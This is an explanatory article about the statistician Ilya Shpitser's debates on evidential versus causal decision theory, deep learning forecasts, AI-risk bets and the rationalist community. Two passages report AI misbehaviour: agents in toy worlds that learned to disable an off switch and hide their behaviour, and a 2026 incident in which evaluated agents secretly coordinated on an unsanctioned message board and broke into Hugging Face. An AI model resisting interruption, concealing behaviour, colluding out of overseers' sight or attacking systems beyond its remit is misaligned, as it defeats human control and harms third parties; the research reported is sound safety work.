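HIV patients who get antiretroviral drugs may die more often than those who don't, because doctors give the drugs to the sickest. A rule that compares the two death rates would withhold a drug that saves lives, and Shpitser argued that EDT is such a rule. As he understands the definition, EDT may use only quantities computed from the observed joint distribution, which gives the frequency of each combination of treatment, condition and outcome. It may not refer to confounders, causes or do(a). He said that anyone who uses those to correct the answer is using CDT under another name.

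He borrowed an illustration from Pearl to explain the difference between observing and intervening. A complete description of how a cup reflects light is enough to draw the cup from any angle, but not to draw it after someone has smashed it.

Shpitser then gave EDT's defenders four problems. In each, a new patient arrives from the same population as the patients in a study, and the aim is to prevent death or disease. The solver knows the correct graph and has enough records that sampling error doesn't matter, but knows nothing else about the new patient.

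| Study | Difficulty | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of a drug | None | Compare the raw death rates |
| Doctors prescribe according to recorded vital signs | Vital signs are a confounder | Adjustment formula |
| Chance decides the early treatment, and doctors decide the later one from the vital signs | Vital signs confound the later treatment and are an effect of the early one | g-formula for treatments over time |
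| People choose a treatment for unrecorded reasons, and it works only through a measured intermediate | The confounder is hidden | Front-door formula |

In general, the raw rates give the right answer only for the randomised trial. Shpitser describes the study with recorded vital signs as a medical version of the smoking lesion problem. In his deliberately odd example for the front-door formula, people who eat faeces acquire gut bacteria that protect them against stomach cancer.

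He asked for a concrete algorithm that would solve all four problems without causal vocabulary. He said that only one person, whom he calls Paul, had made a serious attempt, and that Paul had worked on the problem with two treatments but had run out of time.

### Treatment at two times

In that problem, chance decides whether a patient gets the drug at time 0 (A₀). Doctors then record the patient's vitals (C) and decide about further treatment (A₁) from the vitals and the earlier treatment. Y is 1 if the patient dies. An unrecorded variable U, such as general health, may affect both the vitals and survival. Robins's g-formula, here without a starting condition to average over, gives the risk of death under a policy (a₀, a₁) as

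$$\sum_c E[Y \mid a_0, c, a_1]\; p(c \mid a_0)$$

Some commenters objected that nobody could answer without observing U, or at least without a prior over it. Shpitser compared this to buying more hardware instead of looking for a better algorithm. If U were known, the risk would be an average over both C and U, which one can rearrange:

$$\sum_{c,u} E[Y \mid a_0,c,a_1,u]\, p(c \mid a_0,u)\, p(u) = \sum_c p(c \mid a_0) \sum_u E[Y \mid a_0,c,a_1,u]\, p(u \mid a_0,c)$$

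This step relies on randomisation, which makes A₀ independent of U. Among patients with the same early treatment and vitals, the doctors' later choice is also independent of U. The inner sum is therefore E[Y | a₀, c, a₁], which doesn't involve U and can be calculated from the records.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of patients who receive the early treatment then have poor vitals, compared with 60% of those who do not. Among patients with poor vitals, 40% die if they received the early treatment and 50% die if they did not. Among patients with good vitals, 8% die with the early treatment and 10% without it. Doctors give the later treatment to 90% of patients with poor vitals and 10% of the rest. If everyone is treated at both times, the formula gives a death rate of 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 8% = 20.8%.

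| Policy | Deaths if everyone followed it | Deaths among patients who happened to be treated this way |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both times | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Treat early only | 26.0% | 12.8% |
| Treat late only | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Never treat | 34.0% | 15.7% |

Always treating is the best policy and never treating is the worst, but the raw death rates make never treating look less than half as deadly as always treating. Out of 100 patients treated early, 40 have poor vitals, and doctors treat 36 of them again but only 6 of the other 60. So 86% of the patients treated twice have poor vitals, compared with 14% of those never treated.

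Ordinary adjustment for vitals doesn't fix this. If half the patients got the early treatment, half of all patients have poor vitals. Weighting by that share gives 24% deaths for always treating and 30% for never treating. These estimates correctly show that treating lowers deaths, but they leave out the benefit that comes through better vitals, which is more than half of the total.

### The case for EDT

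EDT's defenders replied that no sensible person would use the raw rates. An agent deciding whether to treat should condition on "I treat this patient" and on everything else it knows, while the records show what happened when other doctors treated other patients for their own reasons. One commenter asked what Shpitser would do if half the records were about hamsters. Nobody would count them, because a hamster's survival is weak evidence about a human's, and a decision theory doesn't need a special rule to exclude them.

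With the invented numbers, this reasoning leads to the right policy. At time 1 the agent has seen the vitals. Among recorded patients with the same vitals and early treatment, nothing else that affects survival influenced who got treated, so the agent can use their death rates. These are 40% with treatment and 50% without it for one reading of the vitals, and 8% and 10% for the other. The agent will therefore treat at time 1 whatever the vitals are. Knowing this at time 0, it expects 20.8% of patients to die with early treatment and 27.2% without it, so it treats then too.

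The agent could also choose the whole policy in advance. Its choice then depends on the dataset and on nothing else about the new patient, so once the dataset is given, the choice and the patient's death have no hidden common cause. If π is the policy, then

$$p(y \mid \pi, \text{data}) = p(y \mid do(\pi), \text{data})$$

and EDT and CDT must agree. In general, an EDT agent facing a series of decisions can get different answers by conditioning on its next act or on its entire policy, but here both lead to treating twice.

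Philosophers make a similar reply, known as the tickle defence, to the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, an agent that notices the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. The usual advice not to smoke is also odd, because if everyone followed it, nobody would smoke and the correlation behind the advice would disappear.

This is a good defence against the charge that EDT has to use raw rates. Shpitser defines EDT more narrowly than philosophers usually do. Their usual definition uses the agent's own degrees of belief, which can draw on more than the frequencies in a set of records.

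### Where the causal knowledge enters

But the records don't include the agent's own decision. To get 20.8%, the agent has to assume that the way vitals respond to early treatment and the way survival depends on vitals and treatment both carry over from the study to its patient. It also has to assume that the doctors' prescribing habits don't. It can't learn from the frequencies which of these to keep.

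Suppose we change the invented study so that doctors gave the early treatment to the sturdier half of the patients instead of assigning it at random, and it does nothing for anyone's vitals. Every frequency in the records can be the same as before. But now half the patients will have poor vitals whether or not they are treated at time 0, so treating only late leads to 24% deaths and treating only early to 30%. A clinic that can give each patient only one treatment should give it early if the study was randomised (26.0% deaths against 27.2%) and late if it was not. No rule that uses only the recorded frequencies can be right in both cases.

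So Shpitser is right that the observed distribution isn't enough, but a defender of EDT can answer that the agent also knows how the study was run. Some commenters proposed that the agent assign probabilities to different causal graphs, update them on the data, and use the result to predict the consequences of its own act. When Shpitser objected that this uses causal analysis, his opponent replied that CDT doesn't own the mathematics, just as a "Pythagorean decision theory" wouldn't own the Pythagorean theorem. Shpitser disagreed, saying that anyone who uses the causal calculus is using CDT or an extension of it.

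At this point the two sides would treat the same patients and disagree only about the name. Another commenter thought they disagreed because they had different ideas of what a decision theory takes as input. If it starts from a description of the problem and some data, as Shpitser seemed to expect, EDT needs a method for getting the probabilities, and the obvious method fails. If it starts from a finished model of the agent's situation, EDT can handle all four problems, but most of the work went into building the model. Either way, someone has to supply the causal knowledge, and in EDT that knowledge can enter only through the agent's beliefs, not through the decision rule.

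### Two chains with the same statistics

In the 2012 debate, Shpitser wrote that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not work out cause and effect from Bayes' theorem alone. Yudkowsky agreed that the reasoner would also need a preference for simpler causal structures, and observations detailed enough to make hidden confounders unlikely. Shpitser had no objection to assigning probabilities to causal models, but he insisted that a causal model contains more information than any probability distribution over the observed variables, because it also specifies what would happen in hypothetical experiments.

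His standard example is a pair of chains, A → B → C and A ← B ← C. Both fit exactly the same distributions, those in which A and C are independent given B, but setting A can change C only in the first chain. He pointed to researchers who had inferred a network of signalling proteins from data and then altered the level of one protein to check that the next one in the network changed.

Yudkowsky was unwilling to treat do() as fundamental, because physics contains no such operation. Shpitser accepted that do() has no place in a description of the whole universe at the lowest level. He said it becomes useful once the description includes agents who can push and prod their surroundings.

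The chains came up again under *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that EDT and CDT agree under two conditions. The agent's beliefs must satisfy all the independences that its causal diagram implies, and the agent must condition on making a choice after receiving particular inputs, not just on making it. The diagram must include the agent and the whole process that leads to its decision. Once the agent conditions on every input to that process, nothing upstream can correlate with the choice, so observing the choice and intervening on it are equivalent.

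Shpitser called the post confused. He said that causal and statistical graphs are different kinds of object, that no decision theory in practical use puts the agent inside the graph, and that the two chains reflect the same statistical beliefs. Christiano answered that they no longer do so when the graph includes the decision:

- decision → A → B → C
- decision → A ← B ← C

In the upper graph, the decision carries information about C. In the lower one, A is a common effect of the decision and B, so the decision is independent of both B and C unless someone conditions on A. Ordinary probabilities can therefore distinguish the two cases when they cover all four variables, but not when they cover only three.

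I find no gap in the logic, but records of A, B and C alone can't supply these beliefs. The agent must either have seen someone set A or assume what would happen, and the clinic faced the same difficulty. Another commenter noted that an agent may also have to decide which facts to find out, including how variables outside its control affect each other, and that EDT and CDT might differ there. One comment on the central argument was that conditioning on all the inputs doesn't work if the agent has no introspective access to some of them.

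Christiano doesn't claim that EDT and CDT agree in every case. If two identical agents face the same choice, an EDT agent treats its own decision as evidence about the other's, while a CDT agent ignores the correlation.

### Newcomb's problem at Oxford

In a comment collected in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, Shpitser mentions a talk he gave "ages ago" at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, on solving Newcomb-type problems with causal graphs. He adds that the idea was not original, since the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had something similar in 2012, and that he finds none of it interesting or relevant to AI safety.

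Spohn argued that even a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He adds the agent's decision situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions, to the graph as a cause of its act. This state of mind also causes the prediction, because the predictor detects it. Intervening only on the act leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is better. Intervening on the state of mind changes the prediction too, and with a 99% accurate predictor this gives the same expected values as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

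The disagreement is then about what an agent can control when it decides. A defender of taking both boxes can reply that the state of mind the predictor examined is in the past. Spohn's approach also puts the agent inside the graph. Shpitser objected to this in Christiano's post, although he limited that objection to decision theories that people use in practice.

### Dawid's decision-theoretic causality

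Statisticians had been debating a related question, whether one can do causal inference without do() or potential outcomes. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, treats causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which a person facing a decision asks when other people's data can help. He adds a variable F, which is "idle" when the treatment arose naturally and otherwise gives the value that someone imposed. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* explains that a variable like F, called a regime indicator, works as a parameter that specifies which probability distribution applies and has no probability of its own.

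The assumptions that EDT's defenders needed are easy to write down in this notation. For the treatment at two times, they are

$$C \perp\!\!\!\perp F \mid A_0 \qquad\qquad Y \perp\!\!\!\perp F \mid (A_0, C, A_1)$$

The left-hand statement means that vitals respond to early treatment in the same way whether the study or the agent assigned it. The right-hand statement means that survival, given the vitals and both treatments, also doesn't depend on which of them assigned the treatments. The 20.8% follows from these two assumptions by ordinary probability. The left-hand statement is false in the variation where doctors picked sturdier patients. Nobody can check either statement from the study's records alone, because F is idle in all of them.

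Shpitser's comment on the article (2022) appeared in the *Journal of Causal Inference*. According to Dawid's *Response to Shpitser* (2022), the comment questioned what role an explicitly decision-focused kind of causal inference would have in empirical science as practised today. Dawid called this a fair point, but said it applies equally to potential outcomes and graphs. In partial defence, he said that scientists need to carry findings from a study into the real world, and that his framework focuses on the assumptions this requires. When Shpitser asked why the approach was based on directed acyclic graphs, Dawid answered that it isn't. Everything one can deduce from such a graph also follows from the algebra of conditional independence, and some sets of assumptions have no graph at all.

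Most of the comment was about a technical point on which the two largely agreed. Dawid introduces an intervention variable only where it represents a real intervention, whereas the usual derivation of the front-door formula also considers setting the mediator, which may be impossible in practice. Shpitser showed that a do-calculus derivation never needs interventions beyond those in the question. Dawid welcomed the result and offered his own proof of the front-door formula, which uses the hidden confounder instead of the variable Shpitser used, the treatment the patient would naturally have taken.

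Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, describes Dawid's framework as compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, establish a correspondence between Dawid's diagrams and potential outcomes using single-world intervention graphs, which split a treatment into the value a person would naturally have taken and the value someone imposes.

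Philosophers still disagree about EDT. David Lewis complained in 1981 that it "commends the ostrich as rational", because it advises people to manage the news they receive. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, where several rival theories give the same answer as EDT. A convincing case against EDT would need other examples. Shpitser's medical examples work only against an agent that has no beliefs about how its own choice differs from the choices in its data.

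## Public views on deep learning, AI risk and the rationalist community

Shpitser was also sceptical of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, because of his distinction between observing and intervening. In 2018 he argued on LessWrong, and offered to bet, that deep learning would not produce human-level AI on any timescale that mattered, even when combined with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards.

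### Regression and experiment

The argument took place under Richard Ngo's *Deep learning – deeper flaws?* (2018), a post that summarised several recent critiques. Judea Pearl, one of the critics, sorts questions into association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if I do this) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). He placed deep learning at the level of association and held that answering questions about actions also requires a causal model. Lake and Baroni found that a network's accuracy on invented commands fell from 99.9% to 20.8% when the test commands were longer than any it had trained on. Irpan noted that a leading program needed about 83 hours of play to match people at an Atari game that people pick up in minutes. Ngo took these problems seriously but still expected the next breakthroughs to come from some kind of neural network.

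One reader suggested that bigger networks and more data might be enough. Shpitser replied from a second account, whose comments LessWrong collects as *All of Ilya Shpitser's Comments + Replies*. He said that deep learning is a way of doing regression (predicting an outcome from inputs), and that causal inference is generally not a regression problem.

In the earlier example, doctors gave a helpful drug mostly to severe cases. A network that predicts recovery from treatment alone will make that drug look harmful, regardless of the network's size or the amount of training data. If severity is added as an input, the network can learn the right recovery rates for each group, but someone still has to know to apply the adjustment formula. Shpitser was happy to use deep learning to estimate those rates, as a "subroutine" of a causal method, and said that people already did so. He objected to crediting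 it with the whole solution.

A commenter called interstice replied that reinforcement learning with deep networks could already play Dota 2, a complicated team video game that seems to require causal thinking. Nobody had programmed a causal model into the system. Interstice thought training had produced the functional equivalent of one, because that is the simplest way to solve a wide range of problems.

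Shpitser agreed that reinforcement learning can handle causes, but for a different reason, namely that it can run a practically unlimited number of experiments in toy worlds. The program picks its own actions, so no hidden cause affects both an action and its result. In early 2022 he made the same point from his main account, IlyaShpitser, writing that classical reinforcement learning "isn't causal, because there's no confounding".

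These two explanations are compatible, because Interstice was describing what a network may contain after training and Shpitser was describing where the information came from. Shpitser's theorems limit what anyone can infer from a given set of observations under given assumptions, but they don't determine what a network will get to observe, so they don't support a forecast about how far deep learning will go. A network that learns from experiments, or from people's written reports of them, has more information than a table of treatments and outcomes provides.

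Shpitser predicted that deep learning methods would "run out of steam", and pointed out that even companies building self-driving cars were combining many hand-engineered parts. Interstice gave at least a 10% chance that very large networks with somewhat better reinforcement learning would be enough for human-level AI.

### Betting on a future in which money may be worthless

Shpitser said he would gladly bet against anyone who expected deep learning and reinforcement learning to produce human-level AI within a stated number of years. Interstice saw a difficulty: the winner might collect in a world that AI had destroyed, or had changed so much that money no longer mattered. To make up for this, interstice asked for odds of 20:1 over 25 years. Shpitser would lose $20 if such an AI appeared and win $1 if it did not. With p as his probability that it would not appear, the bet is worth taking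 if

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 20 \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p \ge \tfrac{20}{21} \approx 95\%$$

Interstice rounded the threshold up to 96%. Shpitser had called himself "fairly sure", which may well mean less than that.

Long odds can make up for only a partial loss in the value of money. Suppose the worried side is offered a bet at 20-to-1 odds, and thinks the AI has a 10% chance of arriving and that a dollar will then buy a fraction v of what it otherwise would. They should accept if 0.1 × 20v is at least 0.9, which requires v to be at least 0.45. If they expect money to be worthless, no odds are good enough.

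Another reader proposed that Shpitser pay first and collect a larger sum later if nothing happened, which would let the worried side spend the money while it still had value. Over 25 years, however, interest matters more than the odds. At 20:1, Shpitser would hand over $20 and get $21 back in 2043, while $20 invested at 4% would grow to about $53. To keep the same odds, the repayment would have to be about $56. He would also have to trust a stranger on the internet to repay him 25 years later.

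Shpitser accepted neither offer. In his view, people who can't turn their insight about AI into winning bets with checkable outcomes have "left the path of empiricism". This was unfair to interstice, who had already offered terms for a bet. Shpitser did invite a bet with a shorter deadline, and interstice offered even money that within five years a two-legged robot would run over rough terrain using skills it had learned from scratch with these methods. The discussion ended without a bet after Shpitser declined, saying that this would not surprise him and that he did not count walking as progress towards general intelligence.

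### The fire alarm of April 2022

The 2022 LessWrong post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* was addressed to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It responded to a week of new papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, and estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In a comment, Shpitser again offered to bet that nothing bad would come of this research in that time.

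A commenter called FeepingCreature said the bet seemed hard to win, meaning that it would be hard to collect the winnings. Shpitser took this as agreement that nothing bad would happen, and asked why, in that case, they should worry. The post's writer replied that the argument did not prove there would be a disaster within seven years, but asked what would prevent one in the following decade if governments still had no way to coordinate. The writer soon withdrew the call for a fire alarm as rash, but stood by the probabilities for roughly human-level AI.

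Another reader directed Shpitser to a more precise offer. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026. They also offered a version ending in 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. The milestones included scores above 80% on every subject of a broad knowledge test and above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

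One objection was that someone who gives danger a 30% chance has no reason to accept 3:1 odds, which require 75% confidence. The reply was that these milestones fall well short of general intelligence and should be much more likely. Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before either deadline. Barnett wrote that the bet was bad even for people who expected slow progress. He also saw a "huge gap" between doing well on a few benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so losing did not mean he had to expect catastrophe soon. Shpitser did not take part in this bet.

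Others have also made bets that pay the worried side first. According to a commenter on the offer, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance and will get a larger sum back if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes another such bet. These bets resemble loans, and a commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer asked why anyone who expected doom wouldn't borrow elsewhere at a lower rate.

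### Causal models in AI safety

Around the start of 2022, Chris Leong, who was writing about counterfactuals in decision theory, asked for Shpitser's thoughts on Newcomb's problem. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for AI safety research, Shpitser mentioned his old Oxford talk on the subject and said that none of this work was interesting or relevant to AI safety. He recommended the literature that uses causal ideas to study fairness and the robustness of models. He also suggested that people who want to worry about the end of the world consider climate change, pandemics and the rise of fascism. Leong asked why Shpitser had given a talk on something he thought irrelevant.

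He did not dismiss all causal work on AI safety, however. In 2021 he had a friendly exchange with the DeepMind researcher Tom Everitt about *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues. These diagrams are causal graphs with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it is trying to maximise. They can show which parts of its environment an agent has a reason to control.

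Everitt and colleagues used them to study what happens when a person can interrupt a program during training. Some algorithms, such as evolutionary search, take every effect of the interruption rule into account. In small simulated worlds, these learned to disable the off switch and to hide what they would otherwise do. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, updates its estimates as if its next action will be the best one available and nobody will override it. Its updates therefore leave out the interruption rule's effect on its later actions, and it learned neither behaviour.

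Shpitser saw that the DeepMind group's interest in policies that operate along only some paths was close to his own work on path-specific effects, and he sent two papers on the subject. Everitt said the second looked quite relevant to something his group was doing "in a rather different context", and asked for a draft of other work Shpitser had mentioned. That work generalised the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which actions move an agent from state to state, by putting a causal model inside every state. Shpitser linked a preliminary version and warned that, unless the model was very simple, using the methods in one paper meant facing the difficulties in another.

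Ryan Carey, one of Everitt's co-authors, later wrote an Oxford doctorate in statistics under Robin Evans, who had worked with Shpitser on nested Markov models. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) discusses where causal models succeed and fail as a guide to safety.

In January 2022, Shpitser also gave detailed advice to PabloAMC, a LessWrong member planning research on causality and AI alignment. He recommended reading the classical literature on causal inference, because machine learning researchers were reinventing much of it, often badly. He defined a causal problem as one where the distribution of interest is larger than the one that produced the data. By this definition, adapting a model to a new setting is a causal problem, but ordinary prediction is not.

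PabloAMC suggested that learning human values might also be a causal problem, since nobody can observe preferences directly and they can act as confounders. He also hoped causal methods would help when an AI changes the world in unforeseen ways. Shpitser thought this was close to impossible with the tools of data science, because there would be no data. His objection is a reason to doubt that proposed remedy, but it doesn't show that the danger is any smaller.

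### The forecasts in late 2026

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are very large neural networks that learn to predict text and then improve through reinforcement learning. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a test in which solvers must work out how unfamiliar environments respond to their actions. People could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that in October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

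Shpitser's prediction that deep learning with reinforcement learning would stall has not held up. He could still say that no system yet matches people at everything, and neither he nor interstice defined human-level AI in their 2018 exchange. The 25-year period in interstice's offer ends in 2043, but if the two had agreed to it, they would probably already disagree about what counts as human-level AI.

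His narrower forecasts were more accurate. When Ngo asked whether he would be surprised if OpenAI's Dota program became superhuman within a few months, he said he wouldn't be, and in April 2019 the program beat the reigning world champions. He also remains right that a network given only treatments and outcomes can't determine an effect when those data fit more than one value for it. Today's systems get around this by learning from much richer sources.

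His 2022 offer to bet that nothing bad would happen is harder to judge. The bet's window of three to seven years runs from April 2025 to April 2029. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

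Something bad has happened in the ordinary sense of the words. Shpitser never said whether he meant that or a catastrophe on the scale feared in the post, which has not occurred, though more than two years remain. His remark about climate change, pandemics and fascism is a judgment about priorities, which no single event could confirm or refute.

### Criticism of the rationalist community

Many LessWrong members call themselves rationalists and describe their way of thinking as Bayesian. Shpitser complained that the forum had many fans of Bayes who could not define the term. Bayes' theorem comes from writing the same joint probability in two ways:

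$$p(a \mid b)\,p(b) = p(b \mid a)\,p(a)$$

Anyone who works with probabilities relies on Bayes' theorem, including frequentists, the statisticians with whom Bayesians usually contrast themselves. Frequentists also measure uncertainty, and statisticians of either school can update an estimate as data arrive. Shpitser defines an analysis as Bayesian when its target is a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer given the data.

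The LessWrong member cubefox answered that the forum is mostly interested in Bayesian epistemology, a philosophical theory of how strongly to believe things, and that this has little to do with Bayesian statistics. This is a fair defence of how the forum uses the word "Bayesian", but it does not support treating the word as a reason to trust a particular data analysis.

When someone claimed that rationalists are very good at forming accurate beliefs, Shpitser raised a causal objection. He said the relevant comparison, one of potential outcomes, is between how well people do after exposure to rationalist ideas and how well the same people would have done without them. A group that attracts clever people will look successful even if its teaching has no effect.

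He was also dismissive of forum posts as a form of research. He wrote that academics compete for attention like everyone else and get it partly through clarity and rigour, so nobody has time for "half-baked ramblings on a blog or forum". He argued that if members really could beat a large professional association over the long run, they should make money from it.

A member called dxu replied that an institution can be wrong without giving anyone a way to profit from the error, which is the central argument of Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Another member, localdeity, thought it useful to turn complaints into business plans and see what gets in the way, but noted that the obstacle is sometimes the law. Someone may be right that American medical training is longer than necessary and still be unable to open a medical school with a shorter program. The same reply applies to Shpitser's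 demand for bets, because failing to make money from a belief is only weak evidence against it.

His harshest comments were about the rationalist community. In a thread about complaints within it, he warned readers of "cult dynamics". Viliam, another member, answered that discussing a problem in public is the opposite of how a cult behaves. When Shpitser suggested that the community selects for people who are bad at spotting such dangers, Viliam replied that members who do spot them may be less visible. Both were guessing, since neither had data on how members compare with other people.

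In late 2021, members argued over whether two organisations close to the forum were cults: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops. Shpitser's comments were mostly mockery. One reader restated the useful part as a reminder that people in cults also believe they are not in one. A moderator wrote that he respected Shpitser's expertise and valued his comments on causal modelling, but that Shpitser's last five comments had negative scores and contained politics and "substance-less snark". He asked for more substantive comments and warned that a ban was otherwise likely.

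Some members took Shpitser's side. One said he would miss having an expert who supplied references and explanations, and that readers could vote down the bad comments. Another thought that a community at risk of repeating its own opinions to itself needs people who don't defer to its leaders. Within months of the warning, Shpitser was giving PabloAMC the advice on causality, although the remark about cult dynamics also came after the warning.

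### COVID-19

Shpitser was a sceptical reader of LessWrong's pandemic coverage. When a writer recommended vitamin D, zinc and possibly the antidepressant fluvoxamine, he asked for references. Another writer proposed judging a vaccine by whether readers would take it rather than do nothing, and told those who would not to explain their reasoning. Shpitser objected that this moved the burden of proof from the scientist to the person getting the vaccine. When he implied that American drug regulators had good reasons for their slow trials, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked him to state those reasons instead of alluding to them.

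Probably in early 2021, Shpitser wrote that many people were "way overconfident" about how transmissible B.1.1.7 was. The variant, later called Alpha, had emerged in southern England. An estimate that it was about 65% more infectious was circulating on LessWrong, along with a forecast of a large American wave between March and May that did not come.

*Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* (Davies et al., 2021) put the variant's reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, 43% to 90% above that of earlier variants. *Increased transmissibility and global spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern as at June 2021* (Campbell et al., 2021), which used data from many countries, put the increase at 29%. The variant did spread faster, but the estimates differed so much that Shpitser was right to distrust a precise figure. When a reader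 asked whether he thought the true number was higher or lower, he gave neither a direction nor a range, so his own estimate can't be checked.
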